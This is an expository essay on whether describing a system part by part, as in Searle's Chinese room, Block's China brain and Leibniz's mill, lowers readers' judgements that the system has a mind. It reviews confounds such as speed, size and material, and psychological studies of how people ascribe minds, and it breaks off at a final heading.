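# Whether describing a system as interacting parts biases judgements about its mind

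## The question and the thought experiments that raise it

Philosophers of mind have built several famous arguments by describing a system part by part and then inviting the reader to judge that it has no mind, or that it lacks a particular mental state. The most widely discussed is the Chinese room, from John Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). The room can be described in two ways. From the outside, people pass in stories written in Chinese, along with questions about them, and get back written answers as good as a native speaker's. On the inside, a man who knows no Chinese recognises the symbols only by their shapes, uses a rule book in English to look up which shapes are paired with them, and hands those back.

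Someone who has heard only the first description would naturally suppose that something in the room understands Chinese. Someone who has heard the second will probably hesitate, and Searle expects them to deny it outright. Yet the same symbols go in and come out in both descriptions, and the man is following his rule book in both. The reader now knows how the answers are produced, and is thinking about a man copying shapes instead of a conversation. The new knowledge may be a good reason to withdraw the earlier judgement, but the change of focus might have made the reader less willing to attribute understanding anyway, whatever the truth about the room.

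A *mental ascription* is a judgement that a system has some mental state, such as understanding, belief or pain. A *whole-system description* covers what a system does as a unit and leaves out its inner workings. A *parts description* explains the same behaviour through the components and how they act on one another. Most complicated things can be described both ways. For example, a driver complains that the car won't start in the cold, while a mechanic talks about the battery and the starter motor. In *The Thought Experiments are Rigged*, a master's thesis in philosophy, Adleberg (2013) argues that parts descriptions make readers unlikely to see a mind in a system, and that several of the best-known thought experiments in the philosophy of mind owe their results to this effect. Experiments can test whether she is right about readers, but it is harder to determine what that would mean for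 the arguments.

### Five scenarios

The oldest case comes from section 17 of Leibniz's *Monadology*, which he began in 1714 and which was first published in 1720, after his death. Leibniz supposes a machine built so that it thinks, feels and perceives. He asks the reader to imagine it enlarged, with its proportions kept, until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but find nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, meaning things without parts, and never to a machine.

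Leibniz grants for the sake of argument that the machine perceives, and asks the visitor only whether anything inside it *explains* a perception. The visitor could answer no and still think that the machine perceives, in some way that inspecting its parts does not reveal. It takes a further step to conclude that nothing in the machine perceives, and scholars disagree about how Leibniz meant to take that step. The mill appears in several of his writings, and *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited* surveys three existing interpretations before adding a fourth to cover some of the other passages.

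Two and a half centuries later, the same kind of visit appears in *The Game* (1961), a Soviet science-fiction story by the physicist Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote under the pen name Dneprov. Fourteen hundred delegates to a congress of young mathematicians spend a Sunday sitting in rows in a stadium, passing binary numbers to their neighbours. Each follows a simple rule. Most add their own number to the one they hear and pass on the sum in a direction that depends on its value. The narrator cuts each number to its first four digits. None of them knows the purpose of the exercise, and a bored student from Saratov leaves before the end.

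The next day the organiser, Professor Zarubin, asks whether anyone in the hall speaks Portuguese, and nobody does. He tells them they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian, with the last word garbled because somebody left early. They had been acting out a Soviet computer, the Ural, with one delegation holding the dictionary, another the rules of grammar and a third the program. Asked whether machines can think, the hall roars "No!" One delegate objects that single neurons have no thoughts either, and that a thought is the joint product of many of them. Zarubin replies that in that case the air above the stadium must have been full of "machine superthoughts" unknown to anyone present, and the objector sits down. The objector gives up too easily, because Zarubin has assumed an answer to the question the hall was supposed to be deciding, which is whether a whole can think when none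 of its parts knows what it is doing. The delegates were also in an unusual position to judge, since they had spent four hours as parts before hearing what the whole had done.

The next two cases are objections to *functionalism*, the view that causal roles define mental states. On this view, a state is pain because of what causes it and what it causes, whatever it is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), the view has roots in Aristotle, but philosophers worked it out fully only in the last third of the twentieth century. One of its attractions is that it allows creatures with a quite different physiology, such as extraterrestrials, to have pains like ours. Critics used this feature against the view, arguing that if the material makes no difference, then some very strange materials should also be able to support mental states.

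Lawrence Davis proposed a thought experiment about pain at an MIT colloquium in 1974. Dennett (1978) reported it in *Why you can't make a computer that feels pain*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his summary. Davis imagined a system that satisfies a functionalist theory of pain, whatever its details, but is built from telephone lines and offices full of staff instead of nerve fibres and brain tissue. Dennett suggests picturing a giant robot run by an army of people inside it. When the staff have done whatever the theory requires for pain, the theory implies that the robot is in pain, and that its pain is as real as anyone's. Davis leaves the reader to decide whether pain could consist in the work of these staff, who may be unmoved as they do it.

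Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), gave the idea its most exact form. He starts from a version of functionalism on which a mind works according to a machine table, a list of rules of the form "in this state, given this input, produce this output and go into that state". He illustrates this with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and has two states. In the first state, a dime brings a Coke and the machine stays in that state, while a nickel brings nothing and moves it to the second. In the second state, a nickel brings a Coke, a dime brings a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin returns the machine to the first. The table specifies only how the two states relate to coins, drinks and each other, so the machine could be built from gears or transistors. Block notes that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine wants anything. The simple version of functionalism is a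 claim about the vastly larger table that describes a person.

Block imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside. Inside its hollow head, the nerves from the sense organs connect to a bank of lights, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the body. A crowd of little men stands in front of a bulletin board, where a card shows the current state. Each man is responsible for one entry in the table that describes you. One man does nothing until the card reads "G" and a certain light comes on, then presses a certain button and changes the card to "M". The men don't need to be bright. Together they give the body the same inputs, outputs and inner transitions that you have. Block calls such a system functionally equivalent to you. In this report, a *functional duplicate* is a system with the same causal organisation as another, built from different material.

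In the larger version, the population of China replaces the little men. A billion citizens carry two-way radios that link them to one another and to the artificial body, satellites overhead display the letters that were on the card, and the arrangement runs for an hour. Many readers know a different version, found in the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room, in which the citizens have telephones and lists of people to call, and the pattern of calls copies the firing of neurons in a brain. Each person in the telephone version stands in for a neuron, so the whole system resembles a brain in its fine structure. Block's citizens carry out entries in a table, and their system need have nothing else in common with a brain. A reader could therefore reasonably be more willing to attribute a mind to the telephone version than to Block's.

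Block claims that there is a "prima facie doubt" whether such a system has any mental states, and especially whether it has qualia. This is a doubt about *phenomenal consciousness*, or whether there is something it is like to be the system. But he finds intuitions about which things have minds especially suspect, because no physical mechanism seems a plausible seat of experience, and a lump of grey tissue seems no better than a crowd of little men. He therefore offers further reasons for taking the doubt seriously. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by Chalmers, cites Searle's suggestion that water pipes or wind machines could also have the right organisation but would not be conscious.

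Searle's own room has a more practical origin, in programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories, including questions whose answers the stories leave unstated. If a story says that a man in a restaurant got a burned hamburger and stormed out without paying, a person will say that he didn't eat it, and so would the program. To refute the claim that such a machine literally understands the story, Searle imagined himself in its place. He receives a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with English rules for matching it to the first, then a third with rules for giving certain symbols back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the rules the program. For comparison, he also answers questions in English about English stories. Both sets of answers look equally good from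 outside, but he knows that the story is about a hamburger only when he works in English, because in Chinese he is matching squiggles.

Searle finds it obvious that he understands no Chinese in this situation, and infers that the computer understands none either, because it has nothing that he lacks. Some researchers at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part, and that the system made up of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle argues against this reply, but he also says, with some embarrassment at having to answer it at all, that only someone in the grip of an ideology could find it plausible.

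### Which mental state, and whose

Adleberg suggests that philosophers who present these thought experiments often seem to reason as follows: if a certain theory of mind were true, a certain system would be conscious; intuitively the system is not conscious; so the theory is false. As she uses the term, and as this report does, an *intuition* is an inclination to judge a case one way. The person judging can override it but cannot observe its causes. Block's argument fits this pattern well, allowing for his caution, but some of the others fit only with difficulty. Adleberg also includes Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact physical copy of Davidson that appears when lightning strikes a dead tree. She counts it as a case of parts description because Davidson presents the copy as a collection of particles. But Davidson's reason for denying that the copy has thoughts is that it has no past. It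 never met his friends, so it cannot recognise them. He would presumably say the same however anyone described its particles.

The five scenarios also concern different mental states. Block asks mainly about experience, and Davis about pain, which is one kind of experience. Searle asks about understanding, in the sense that he understands English and his adding machine understands nothing. The stadium scenario is about whether any thinking took place, since nobody doubts that a translation did. Leibniz's mill is strictly about "perception" rather than experience, and he means much less by the word than a modern reader would expect. In section 14 he defines perception as a state that represents many things within a single substance, distinguishes it from consciousness, and criticizes the followers of Descartes for ignoring perceptions of which we are unaware.

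These differences matter for studying the judgements, because a parts description could lower ascriptions of pain without lowering ascriptions of knowledge or understanding. A person might agree that a large company knows its competitors' prices but find it absurd that the company could have a headache. Philosophers disagree about how closely these states are connected. In his later work, Searle treats understanding and consciousness as nearly inseparable. According to the encyclopedia's entry on the Chinese room, someone who rejects that link could hold that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot has the consciousness of a dog but doesn't understand language.

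The thought experiments also differ in what the reader has to judge. Block and Davis ask about the whole system from the start. Searle begins with the man, who everyone agrees doesn't understand Chinese, and argues from him to the whole room. Zarubin argues the same way from his fourteen hundred delegates. A reader who agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese has not yet judged the room. If an experimenter worded the question loosely, some people would answer about the man and others about the room, so the number who answered "no" would mean very little.

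### Three claims to keep apart

The suspicion that these scenarios mislead people combines three claims, one about how readers respond, one about why they respond that way, and one about the systems themselves. Evidence for one claim is often not evidence for the next.

The claim that a parts description lowers mental ascriptions means that people who read a parts description of a system ascribe a mental state to it less often, or with less confidence, than people who read a whole-system description of the same system. A *presentation effect* is a difference in judgement that comes from the description, while the system stays the same. None of the five scenarios establishes such an effect, because each author gives one main description and reports or predicts a judgement, without finding out what people would have said after reading a different description. A reader who denies pain to Davis's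 robot might have denied it just as firmly without knowing about the office staff, after hearing only about a giant robot that cries out when something hits it.

If the effect is real, its cause is still in question. Adleberg proposes that people think a system conscious only if they see it as an agent, and that a mechanical explanation stops them from seeing it that way. The philosopher David Barnett proposes instead that people ordinarily conceive of a conscious being as something simple, so any mention of components counts against it. A drop in ascriptions of consciousness after people read about the rule book would fit both accounts equally well. It would also fit a third, more mundane explanation, that readers learned something relevant about the room and changed their minds accordingly.

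A further claim is that the lowered judgement is mistaken. That is true only if the system has the mental state that readers deny it, and surveying readers cannot establish this. Block imagines a toy theory on which pain is the state that skin damage causes and that in turn causes worry and a cry of "ouch", where worry causes a wrinkled brow. He remarks that it would be easy to build a machine that meets these conditions, with artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two internal states wired up in the right order. Suppose one group of people reads only that the machine cries out and wrinkles its brow whenever something damages its skin. A second group reads that skin damage switches on one state, which starts the tape and switches on another state, which works the brow. If far fewer people in the second group said that the machine feels pain, that would be a presentation effect,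 perhaps a large one. But the second group's judgements would be more accurate, because the machine feels nothing.

The machine also shows why the cause of the effect needs separate study. Some people in the second group may have lowered their judgement because they learned that the cry was a recording, which is a good reason. Others may find it hard to attribute pain to anything once they know how it works. Both kinds of reader give the same answer about the tape recorder, but they would disagree about a system that does feel pain.

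In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett sketches a flow chart of a mind, with components for perception, control, memory and speech, and asks what it would be like to be a thing built to that plan. At first the answer seems to be that it would be like nothing. Each component does its job without experiencing anything, and although the thing might tell us about its experiences, inside "it is all darkness, a hoax". He then points out that it is dark inside your skull too, and that the processes in your grey matter are also unperceived. Someone who read a thorough account of neurons and concluded that their owner felt nothing would be wrong, though the same reasoning might have led them to the correct conclusion about a tape recorder.

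There is no agreed answer against which to check judgements about Block's nation or Searle's room, so the argument has moved to whether those judgements count as evidence at all. Adleberg concludes that intuitions about whether a system is conscious are unreliable if they come from a mechanical description of it. She does not claim that the nation of China would be conscious. If she is right, a philosopher who denies that it would be could still be correct, but would need another reason.

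## What changes along with a description in parts

If a survey found that most people deny understanding to the Chinese room, the description in parts would be only one possible explanation. Searle's readers also learn that the room consists mostly of paper, and they can easily infer that it must be slow. They see it from the viewpoint of a man who cannot read the symbols, and they learn very little about the content of the answers. A neuroscience textbook also describes a system in parts, but that system has the ordinary size, speed and material of a brain. Comparing reactions to the room with reactions to a fluent Chinese speaker would not yet show that the description in parts caused the difference, because the two stories differ in half a dozen ways.

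### Five settings and a point of view

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett reprinted Searle's article, with a commentary, in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). They treat the Chinese room as one product of an imaginary generator of thought experiments, which is controlled by knobs. One knob sets the material of the simulated mind, which could be neurons, water pipes, or toilet paper and stones. Another sets how finely the simulation copies a human brain, from the particles in its atoms up to its concepts and ideas. A third sets the simulation's physical size. A fourth sets the size and nature of the "demon", their name for whoever or whatever carries out the steps, including whether it is alive. The last sets the demon's speed.

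Hofstadter and Dennett describe the Chinese room as a simulation with several settings. Its material is paper and symbols, its level of detail is concepts and ideas, and it is the size of a room. The demon who runs it is an ordinary man who performs one operation every few seconds. The reader can also choose a viewpoint. Hofstadter and Dennett imagine the simulated Chinese speaker as a woman who could tell us in Chinese whether she understands. Searle wants the reader to disregard her and ask the man. Hofstadter and Dennett think the settings make this easy to accept, because the man is our size, speaks our language and works at about our speed, whereas the woman might produce one answer a century.

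The obvious way to use such a generator is to change one feature at a time and see whether the judgement changes. If the man worked a billion times faster, the room might answer at the pace of conversation. If a clockwork arm replaced him, the room would no longer contain a person who fails to understand. A third variant could shrink everything to fit in a thimble. Each variant still has a rule book and a stock of symbols, and the reader still gets a description in parts. If people are more willing to ascribe understanding to the fast room, some of their reluctance about the original came from its slowness.

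In practice, turning one knob tends to turn others. Few readers could imagine being a man who performs a billion operations in the blink of an eye, so turning up the speed also makes them less drawn to his viewpoint. Hofstadter and Dennett's main example, from the philosopher John Haugeland, turns all the knobs at once. Haugeland imagined a woman whose neurons can no longer send neurotransmitters to one another. Whenever one neuron would have signalled to the next, a tiny, extremely fast demon in her brain stimulates the next one in the right way, so her brain carries on as if it were healthy. Haugeland asked whether she still thinks. Searle said she does, because her neurons still have the right causal powers and only need some help.

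Hofstadter and Dennett see this as Searle accepting the systems reply, the Berkeley researchers' answer to him. But the woman differs from the room in every setting, including the material. Since Searle thinks that the causal powers of brain tissue matter, he can accept that the woman understands and deny that the room does without contradicting himself. Hofstadter and Dennett come closer to a controlled comparison when they enlarge the woman's brain to the size of the Earth and have a human-sized demon work in it at a human pace. The neurons and their wiring stay as they were. Anyone who thought that the woman understood, but denies that the planet-sized brain does, must be reacting to its size, its slowness, or the demon, who is now easier to identify with.

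### Speed

At three seconds per operation, a man would need about five weeks to carry out a million operations, which even an old computer could do in a second or so. Hofstadter and Dennett estimate that running one of the programs of their day by hand would take days, weeks or months. Searle says only that the man gets very good at following the instructions.

Such a slow process might not be thinking, or it might be thinking but go unrecognised. In *Could a Machine Think?*, the philosophers Churchland and Churchland (1990) illustrate how slowness can hide a real phenomenon. They imagine a critic in the 1860s, when James Clerk Maxwell has just proposed that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic describes a man in a dark room pumping a bar magnet up and down. On Maxwell's theory the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, but it is pitch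 black. The critic concludes that no movement of forces could ever amount to light.

The critic is wrong because the magnet moves about 10<sup>15</sup> times too slowly to produce visible light. A magnet that goes up and down once a second gives off waves about 300,000 kilometres long, which are also far too weak for a human eye to detect. Maxwell could truthfully say that the room is full of a very feeble form of light, even though people would laugh at him.

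The critic's argument copies the form of Searle's. Searle argued that programs are purely formal ("syntactic"), that minds have contents ("semantics"), and that syntax is not enough for semantics, so programs are not enough for minds. The critic's version begins with the premise that electricity and magnetism are forces and concludes that they are not enough for light. Churchland and Churchland argue that the third premise in both versions already assumes most of the conclusion, and that the picture of a dark room makes this premise tempting without giving any reason to believe it. They don't think the Chinese room understands Chinese, but they base this on the poor record of rule-following programs at tasks that brains do quickly, such as recognising objects, rather than on how the room strikes an observer.

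Searle (1990) rejects the analogy in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, published in the same issue of *Scientific American*. Physics explains light through the physical effects of electromagnetic radiation. He argues that symbols, considered only as symbols, have no physical powers beyond bringing about the next step of the program, so further research cannot discover hidden ones. Symbols also have no fixed meaning. The man might decide that his stand for chess moves, while a woman looking in through the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle grants that the physical machine running the program has causal powers, and that logic alone does not rule out its giving off consciousness as it gives off heat. But the machinery would then be producing the consciousness, and he is attacking the view that the right program is enough by itself, whatever it runs on.

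This reply may well defeat the analogy, but it doesn't show that the reader's reaction to the room is reliable. Searle calls it a logical truth that symbols alone cannot have mental contents. If he is right, the room lacks understanding at any speed, and we can know that without picturing it. People who do picture it could still be reacting to how slow it is.

In each of the four studies in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* (Morewedge, Preston and Wegner, 2007), people ascribed the most mind to things that moved at about human speed. In the first study, 240 people rated animals, plants, humans and a rock for how fast they move and how much they appear to have a mind. The further a thing's perceived speed was from that of humans, the less mind people ascribed to it, with average correlations between −.44 and −.63 in three samples. This is weak evidence about the effect of speed,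 because people's existing opinions about animals such as sloths and houseflies could have affected their ratings.

The next study used unfamiliar targets and varied their speed. Sixty-three students each watched nine films of robots, toy figures or moving shapes. Three films showed a medium speed that matched a human gait, three were much slower, and three were 2.5 to 8 times faster. The students rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each target seemed. Ratings were highest at the medium speed and lowest for the fast films. The effect size was .15, meaning that speed accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation that the analysis assigned to either speed or chance. In another study, 49 students watched people walk down a city street at roughly 0.7, 1.35 or 2 metres per second. The slow walkers got the lowest ratings and those at an average pace the highest, with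 an effect size of .26.

The last study is the most relevant here because the target never changed. Ninety-four students watched a purple blob ooze along a street, eating a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob moved identically in all three versions of the film, but the animated people around it moved at the blob's pace, a third of that pace or 3.3 times that pace. Students ascribed the most mind to the blob when it moved at the same pace as the people, though nothing about the blob could have justified the difference. The effect was small (.04) and only just reached the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

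All four studies concern visible movement, and none had participants read about inner workings. The slowness of the Chinese room is mostly internal, although an observer would notice a very long wait for an answer. It is also unclear what the ratings measured. In a later reanalysis of the idea, *Timescale Halo*, Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014) draw on two further studies with videos of walkers to suggest that people may feel more positive about those who walk at an average speed. This explanation fits the earlier walking study well, since three of its four questions asked whether the person seemed competent, intelligent or smart, but it is less clear why people would feel positive about a blob that eats cars.

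### Size and material

Leibniz enlarges his machine only so that a visitor can enter it, and he leaves its workings unchanged. Later authors need large systems because they use people as the components.

Searle also imagines a crowd, in reply to researchers who placed their hopes in neural networks, computer models loosely based on the brain. He replaces the one man in a room with a gymnasium full of English speakers who carry out the operations of a network's nodes and connections. None of them knows any Chinese, and he sees no way for the gym as a whole to learn what Chinese words mean. Churchland and Churchland reply that no neuron understands English either, and that the gym is much too small. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with some 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so a simulation with one person for every neuron and a running child for every connection needs at least 10<sup>14</sup>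 people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths. At one person per neuron, a billion citizens with telephones could stand in for only one neuron in a hundred.

Hofstadter and Dennett have a similar complaint about the original room. Searle mocks the idea that a man together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese, but they estimate that a program able to pass as a person would fill millions or billions of pages. A later dispute in The New York Review of Books was about their misquoting the phrase as "a few slips of paper". In the reply, Searle is asked how he could think the difference between the two phrases so dramatic. He had some reason to, because "a few" specifies a small quantity, and they were accusing him of hiding how much paper the program would need.

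People who picture the system at its proper size reach different conclusions about its mind. The Churchlands think that a full-scale gym would be a large, slow and oddly made brain, and that we should assume by default that it would think. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagines the room expanded to the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he takes this to show how implausible it is that any separate understanding would arise. Ordinary readers might agree with either view.

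The material the parts are made of raises a different problem. The encyclopedia describes a variation in which Searle gives the man a set of water pipes arranged like the neurons of a Chinese speaker, with a program that tells him which valves to open. Searle finds it obvious that nothing in this setup understands Chinese. But the man now only controls the flow of water, so his ignorance of Chinese no longer supports that conclusion, and readers have to rely on a feeling that waterworks don't understand things. In 1990 Searle suggested a computer built from old beer cans, wires and windmills. Beer cans are both comical and unfamiliar as computer parts, and a reader might be responding to either quality.

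Searle also believes that material can matter to whether a system thinks, because the system needs causal powers equivalent to a brain's. If he is right, someone who becomes less willing to attribute a mind to the system on hearing about the pipes may be responding to relevant evidence. A functionalist would say that the pipes are irrelevant. In a passage that Hofstadter and Dennett quote, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn came close to changing the material alone. He imagines chips replacing your brain cells, each with the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaces. He suggests that you would go on speaking exactly as before, but that on Searle's view you would eventually stop meaning anything by what you said.

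### The view from inside

Searle introduces the Chinese room with a general way to test a theory of mind, which is to ask what it would be like if your own mind worked as the theory says. This puts the reader inside the room from the beginning, in the place of whoever carries out the steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden objected that a reader who takes this perspective will naturally fail to see the larger picture.

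In 1948 Alan Turing described a "paper machine" for chess, a set of written instructions that a person could follow without knowing the game, or even that it was a game. Someone watching the board might see good moves and think that a strong player was in the next room. We can conclude from the operator's confusion that he doesn't know how to play chess, but we would want to look at the moves before judging the whole arrangement.

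Searle replies that the man could memorise the rule book and all the symbols, do the calculations in his head, and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Hofstadter and Dennett find the feat absurd, since people have trouble memorising a paragraph. Even if he could do it, the reader would still be relying on the same English speaker's report. The philosophers David Cole and Ned Block argue that he would resemble a case of multiple personality, with a second person in his head who understands Chinese. If so, he could report on that person no better than he could in the room.

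### Components that have minds

The mill contains only moving parts, but in the other four scenarios at least some of the components are people, so the reader can imagine questioning them. The man in the Chinese room can sincerely say that he understands no Chinese, whereas a computer's processor has no beliefs about what it understands. Hofstadter and Dennett call the fact that he is alive irrelevant and misleading, because they think nearly all the understanding would lie in the billions of symbols.

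In *Thought and thought experiments*, Cole (1984) turned this feature against the argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the case, he supposes that each of his own neurons is conscious and fully aware that its neighbours douse it with neurotransmitters, that it fires, and that it squirts neurotransmitters at other neurons. If told that together they were producing a mind that understands English, the neurons would find the idea implausible. They would be wrong, because Cole understands English. Even if they all thought only in Chinese, they could still be producing an English speaker. Cole concludes that we should not trust the intuitions of whatever implements a system.

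The case works because we already know that Cole has a mind. The reader must agree that he would keep it if his neurons acquired minds of their own, which a determined critic could deny. But the case changes fewer things than the other scenarios. Cole's brain keeps its normal size, speed and material, and he can do everything he could do before. The reader learns only that the parts are conscious and is asked to see things as they do, yet this is enough to make a real mind look unlikely.

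Cuda (1985) adds the conscious components gradually. He starts with an ordinary man called Fred and a pool of homunculi, tiny people who know a lot about neurophysiology and carry devices that can read and change the state of a neuron. In a series of operations, the homunculi take over from Fred's neurons one at a time. Readers who would deny that a head full of homunculi has a mind must then explain what happened to Fred's mind. Cuda aims the argument at people who, like Searle, accept that minds are physical but reject functionalism because it implies that things like brains made of water pipes would be conscious.

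### What the system does as a whole

A writer who spends a page describing the rule book in Searle's Chinese room may say little about the conversation. Searle's 1990 version includes a single exchange, in which the room is asked about its favourite colour and answers that it is blue, though green is nice too. His original article moves from Schank's restaurant programs to a room that could pass for a native speaker. Hofstadter and Dennett compare this switch to a conjuring trick, because a program that can pass for a person in any conversation is enormously more complex than one that answers questions about hamburgers. A reader who is still thinking of the restaurant program could reasonably deny that it understands much.

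Cole later filled in some of the missing conversation. In his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the people outside ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is, what they had for breakfast and what they think of Mao. The answers would not be Searle's, and would not draw on his memories or opinions. The encyclopedia extends the idea to a room that controls a robot. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might mention an old friend, while Searle, asked in English over the telephone, might complain about his four walls and endless instruction books. These examples give the reader a possible mind to consider besides the man, who is the only candidate in the original story, though they don't prove that anyone understands the Chinese.

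Searle himself expected that knowing what is inside a system would lower people's judgements of its mind. Critics asked him to consider a robot that behaves indistinguishably from a person and has a computer in its head simulating a brain. According to the encyclopedia, he agreed that it would be reasonable to ascribe understanding to the robot, but only until you found out how it worked. He would count that discovery as a good reason to change your mind. The robot acts at a normal speed and has no little man inside, and you can see what it can do without having to imagine it. But when you open its head, you still learn two things at once: that its behaviour comes from components shuffling symbols, and that the components are electronic.

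The table compares the five original scenarios and three of the later ones on these factors. "Not stated" means that the author leaves the reader to imagine the detail.

| Scenario | Speed | Size | Material | Reader's position | Components with minds | What the reader learns about the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibniz's mill | Not stated | Large enough to walk into | Moving parts | Visitor inside | None | It thinks, feels and perceives |
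| Dneprov's stadium | Four hours for one sentence | A stadium | People passing numbers | With a narrator who was one of the parts | 1,400 delegates | It translated one sentence |
| Davis's robot | Not stated | Giant | Telephone lines and staffed offices | Outside, knowing about the staff | Office staff | It meets a theory's conditions for pain |
| Block's nation | Not stated; runs for an hour | A country | People, radios and satellites | Outside, knowing about the citizens | A billion citizens | It behaves as a person would |
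| Searle's room | Very slow, if a man does the work | A room | Paper and a man | In the man's place | One man | It gives good answers about stories |
| Searle's gym | Not stated | A gymnasium | People | Outside, knowing about the people | Everyone in the gym | It answers Chinese questions correctly |
| Haugeland's demon | Normal for the woman; the demon is extremely fast | A brain | Neurons and a demon | With the woman or the demon | One demon | She behaves as she would if healthy |
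| Cole's neurons | Normal | A brain | Neurons | In the neurons' place | Every neuron | Cole is an ordinary English speaker |

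## Psychological explanations of lower mental ascriptions

Even if readers ascribed less of a mind to a system when they read about its parts, and the two descriptions of it were matched for speed, size, material and the other features in the table, the reason would still be unclear. Alan Turing noticed a similar tendency, and suggested a cause, more than three decades before Searle wrote about the Chinese room.

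### Explaining and explaining away

Turing wrote in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* that whether we regard something as intelligent depends on our own state of mind and training as much as on the thing itself. We feel little temptation to see intelligence in behaviour that we can explain and predict, or that seems to follow no plan. So two people could disagree about the same object because one of them had found out the rules of its behaviour.

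In Turing's example, two people observe the same object, as in a presentation effect, but the better-informed one knows its rules and can work out what it will do next. Readers of Searle's Chinese room argument learn only that the room follows rules, not what the rules are, so they could not predict its next answer any better than someone who had been exchanging notes with it. If they still ascribe less understanding to the room, the ability to predict a system cannot be the whole cause.

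Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wanted to produce the change of mind that Turing described. His 1966 article presents ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by looking for key words in what a person typed and turning the person's phrases into questions. He compares it to a foreigner who understands only "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The article opens with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. Weizenbaum writes that once observers understand how a program works, they think "I could have written that" and stop regarding it as intelligent.

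People who changed their minds about ELIZA after reading this were surely right to do so. They had learned that the program produced its sympathetic questions by rearranging words, without any information about unhappiness, which is a good reason to think it understood nobody. "I could have written that" is a worse reason, because it is about how hard the program was to write, and a program that did understand people might be quite short.

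In a 1973 article on mechanism and responsibility, Dennett contrasted two ways of explaining behaviour. A chess player might say that a computer moved its knight because it wanted to protect its queen, while an engineer could trace the same move through the circuits. Adleberg cites Dennett's suggestion that treating a system as a mechanism seems to discourage "any explanation in terms of beliefs, desires, and intentions". Dennett thought that both kinds of explanation could be true of the same person. People may still find it hard to keep both in mind, and Nahmias and colleagues later used vignettes about brains to look for this difficulty.

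### The AGENCY model

Turing, Weizenbaum and Dennett describe the tendency but say little about the psychology behind it. The most detailed attempt to explain it starts from research on infants. The psychologist Susan Johnson proposed that surface cues lead infants to classify a thing as an agent, after which they follow its gaze, imitate it and expect it to pursue goals. Arico (2010), in *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, adds the ascription of consciousness to these responses. He and three co-authors called the resulting account the *AGENCY model*.

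Imagine a wind-up toy with painted eyes that rolls across the floor, bumps into a shoe and turns round. The eyes, the change of direction and the apparent reaction to the shoe are cues that cause someone watching to classify the toy as an agent, quickly and without deciding to. The classification then inclines the person to think that the toy is trying to get somewhere and that the collision might have hurt. Finally, through slower reasoning, the person remembers that it is a toy and denies that it felt anything. The denial takes a little longer than it would for the shoe, because the person has to overcome the earlier inclination.

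"Agent" here means anything that seems to respond to its surroundings and cause its own actions, whether or not it can plan or tell right from wrong.

An experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel shows how few cues people need to see something as an agent. In 1944 they showed 34 people a two-and-a-half-minute film in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a circle move around a box, and asked them to write down what happened. As Adleberg recounts, 33 of them freely described the shapes as agents, and at least one wrote of men and women in a complicated social situation. The remaining viewer described the film in geometric terms but called one of the triangles "he" near the end.

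The viewers may have been speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a printer stubborn. Adleberg replies that when she watches two triangles push against each other and back away, she is immediately inclined to think of them as fighting, although she knows that triangles have no minds. This is plausible, but it relies on her own experience of the films. Thinking of the triangles as fighting also mostly means attributing intentions to them, and the film provides much less evidence that people are inclined to think a triangle feels pain.

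Arico, Fiala and colleagues (2011) tested that further step in *The Folk Psychology of Consciousness*. They showed people 120 pairs, each made up of a thing and a property, and gave them two seconds to accept or reject each one. The things included mammals, birds, insects, plants, vehicles and natural objects that move. The properties included "feels pain", "feels happy" and "feels anger", which the researchers combined as simple conscious states, and others such as "made of metal" and "hunts". Asking about pain instead of consciousness was practical because ordinary speakers have no everyday word for consciousness in the philosophers' sense, as Reuter points out in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*.

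Insects have eyes and move responsively, so the model predicts that people will ascribe simple conscious states to them more readily than to plants or vehicles. According to Adleberg, people accepted such states in 70 per cent of trials with insects, 10 per cent with plants, and 6 per cent each with vehicles and moving natural objects. They also took longer to deny feelings to insects than to vehicles or moving natural objects.

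The difference in acceptance is large, but it may reflect what people already believe, since many think that insects can feel pain and two seconds is long enough to recall a belief. The response times are better evidence for an automatic inclination, because someone who had always thought that ants feel nothing would have no other obvious reason to hesitate. However, *Determinism and attributions of consciousness* (Björnsson and Shepherd, 2020) notes that people were also slow to deny feelings to plants, which have no eyes and don't move from place to place. If people hesitate over plants because plants are alive, they may hesitate over insects at least partly for the same reason.

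### From cues to parts descriptions

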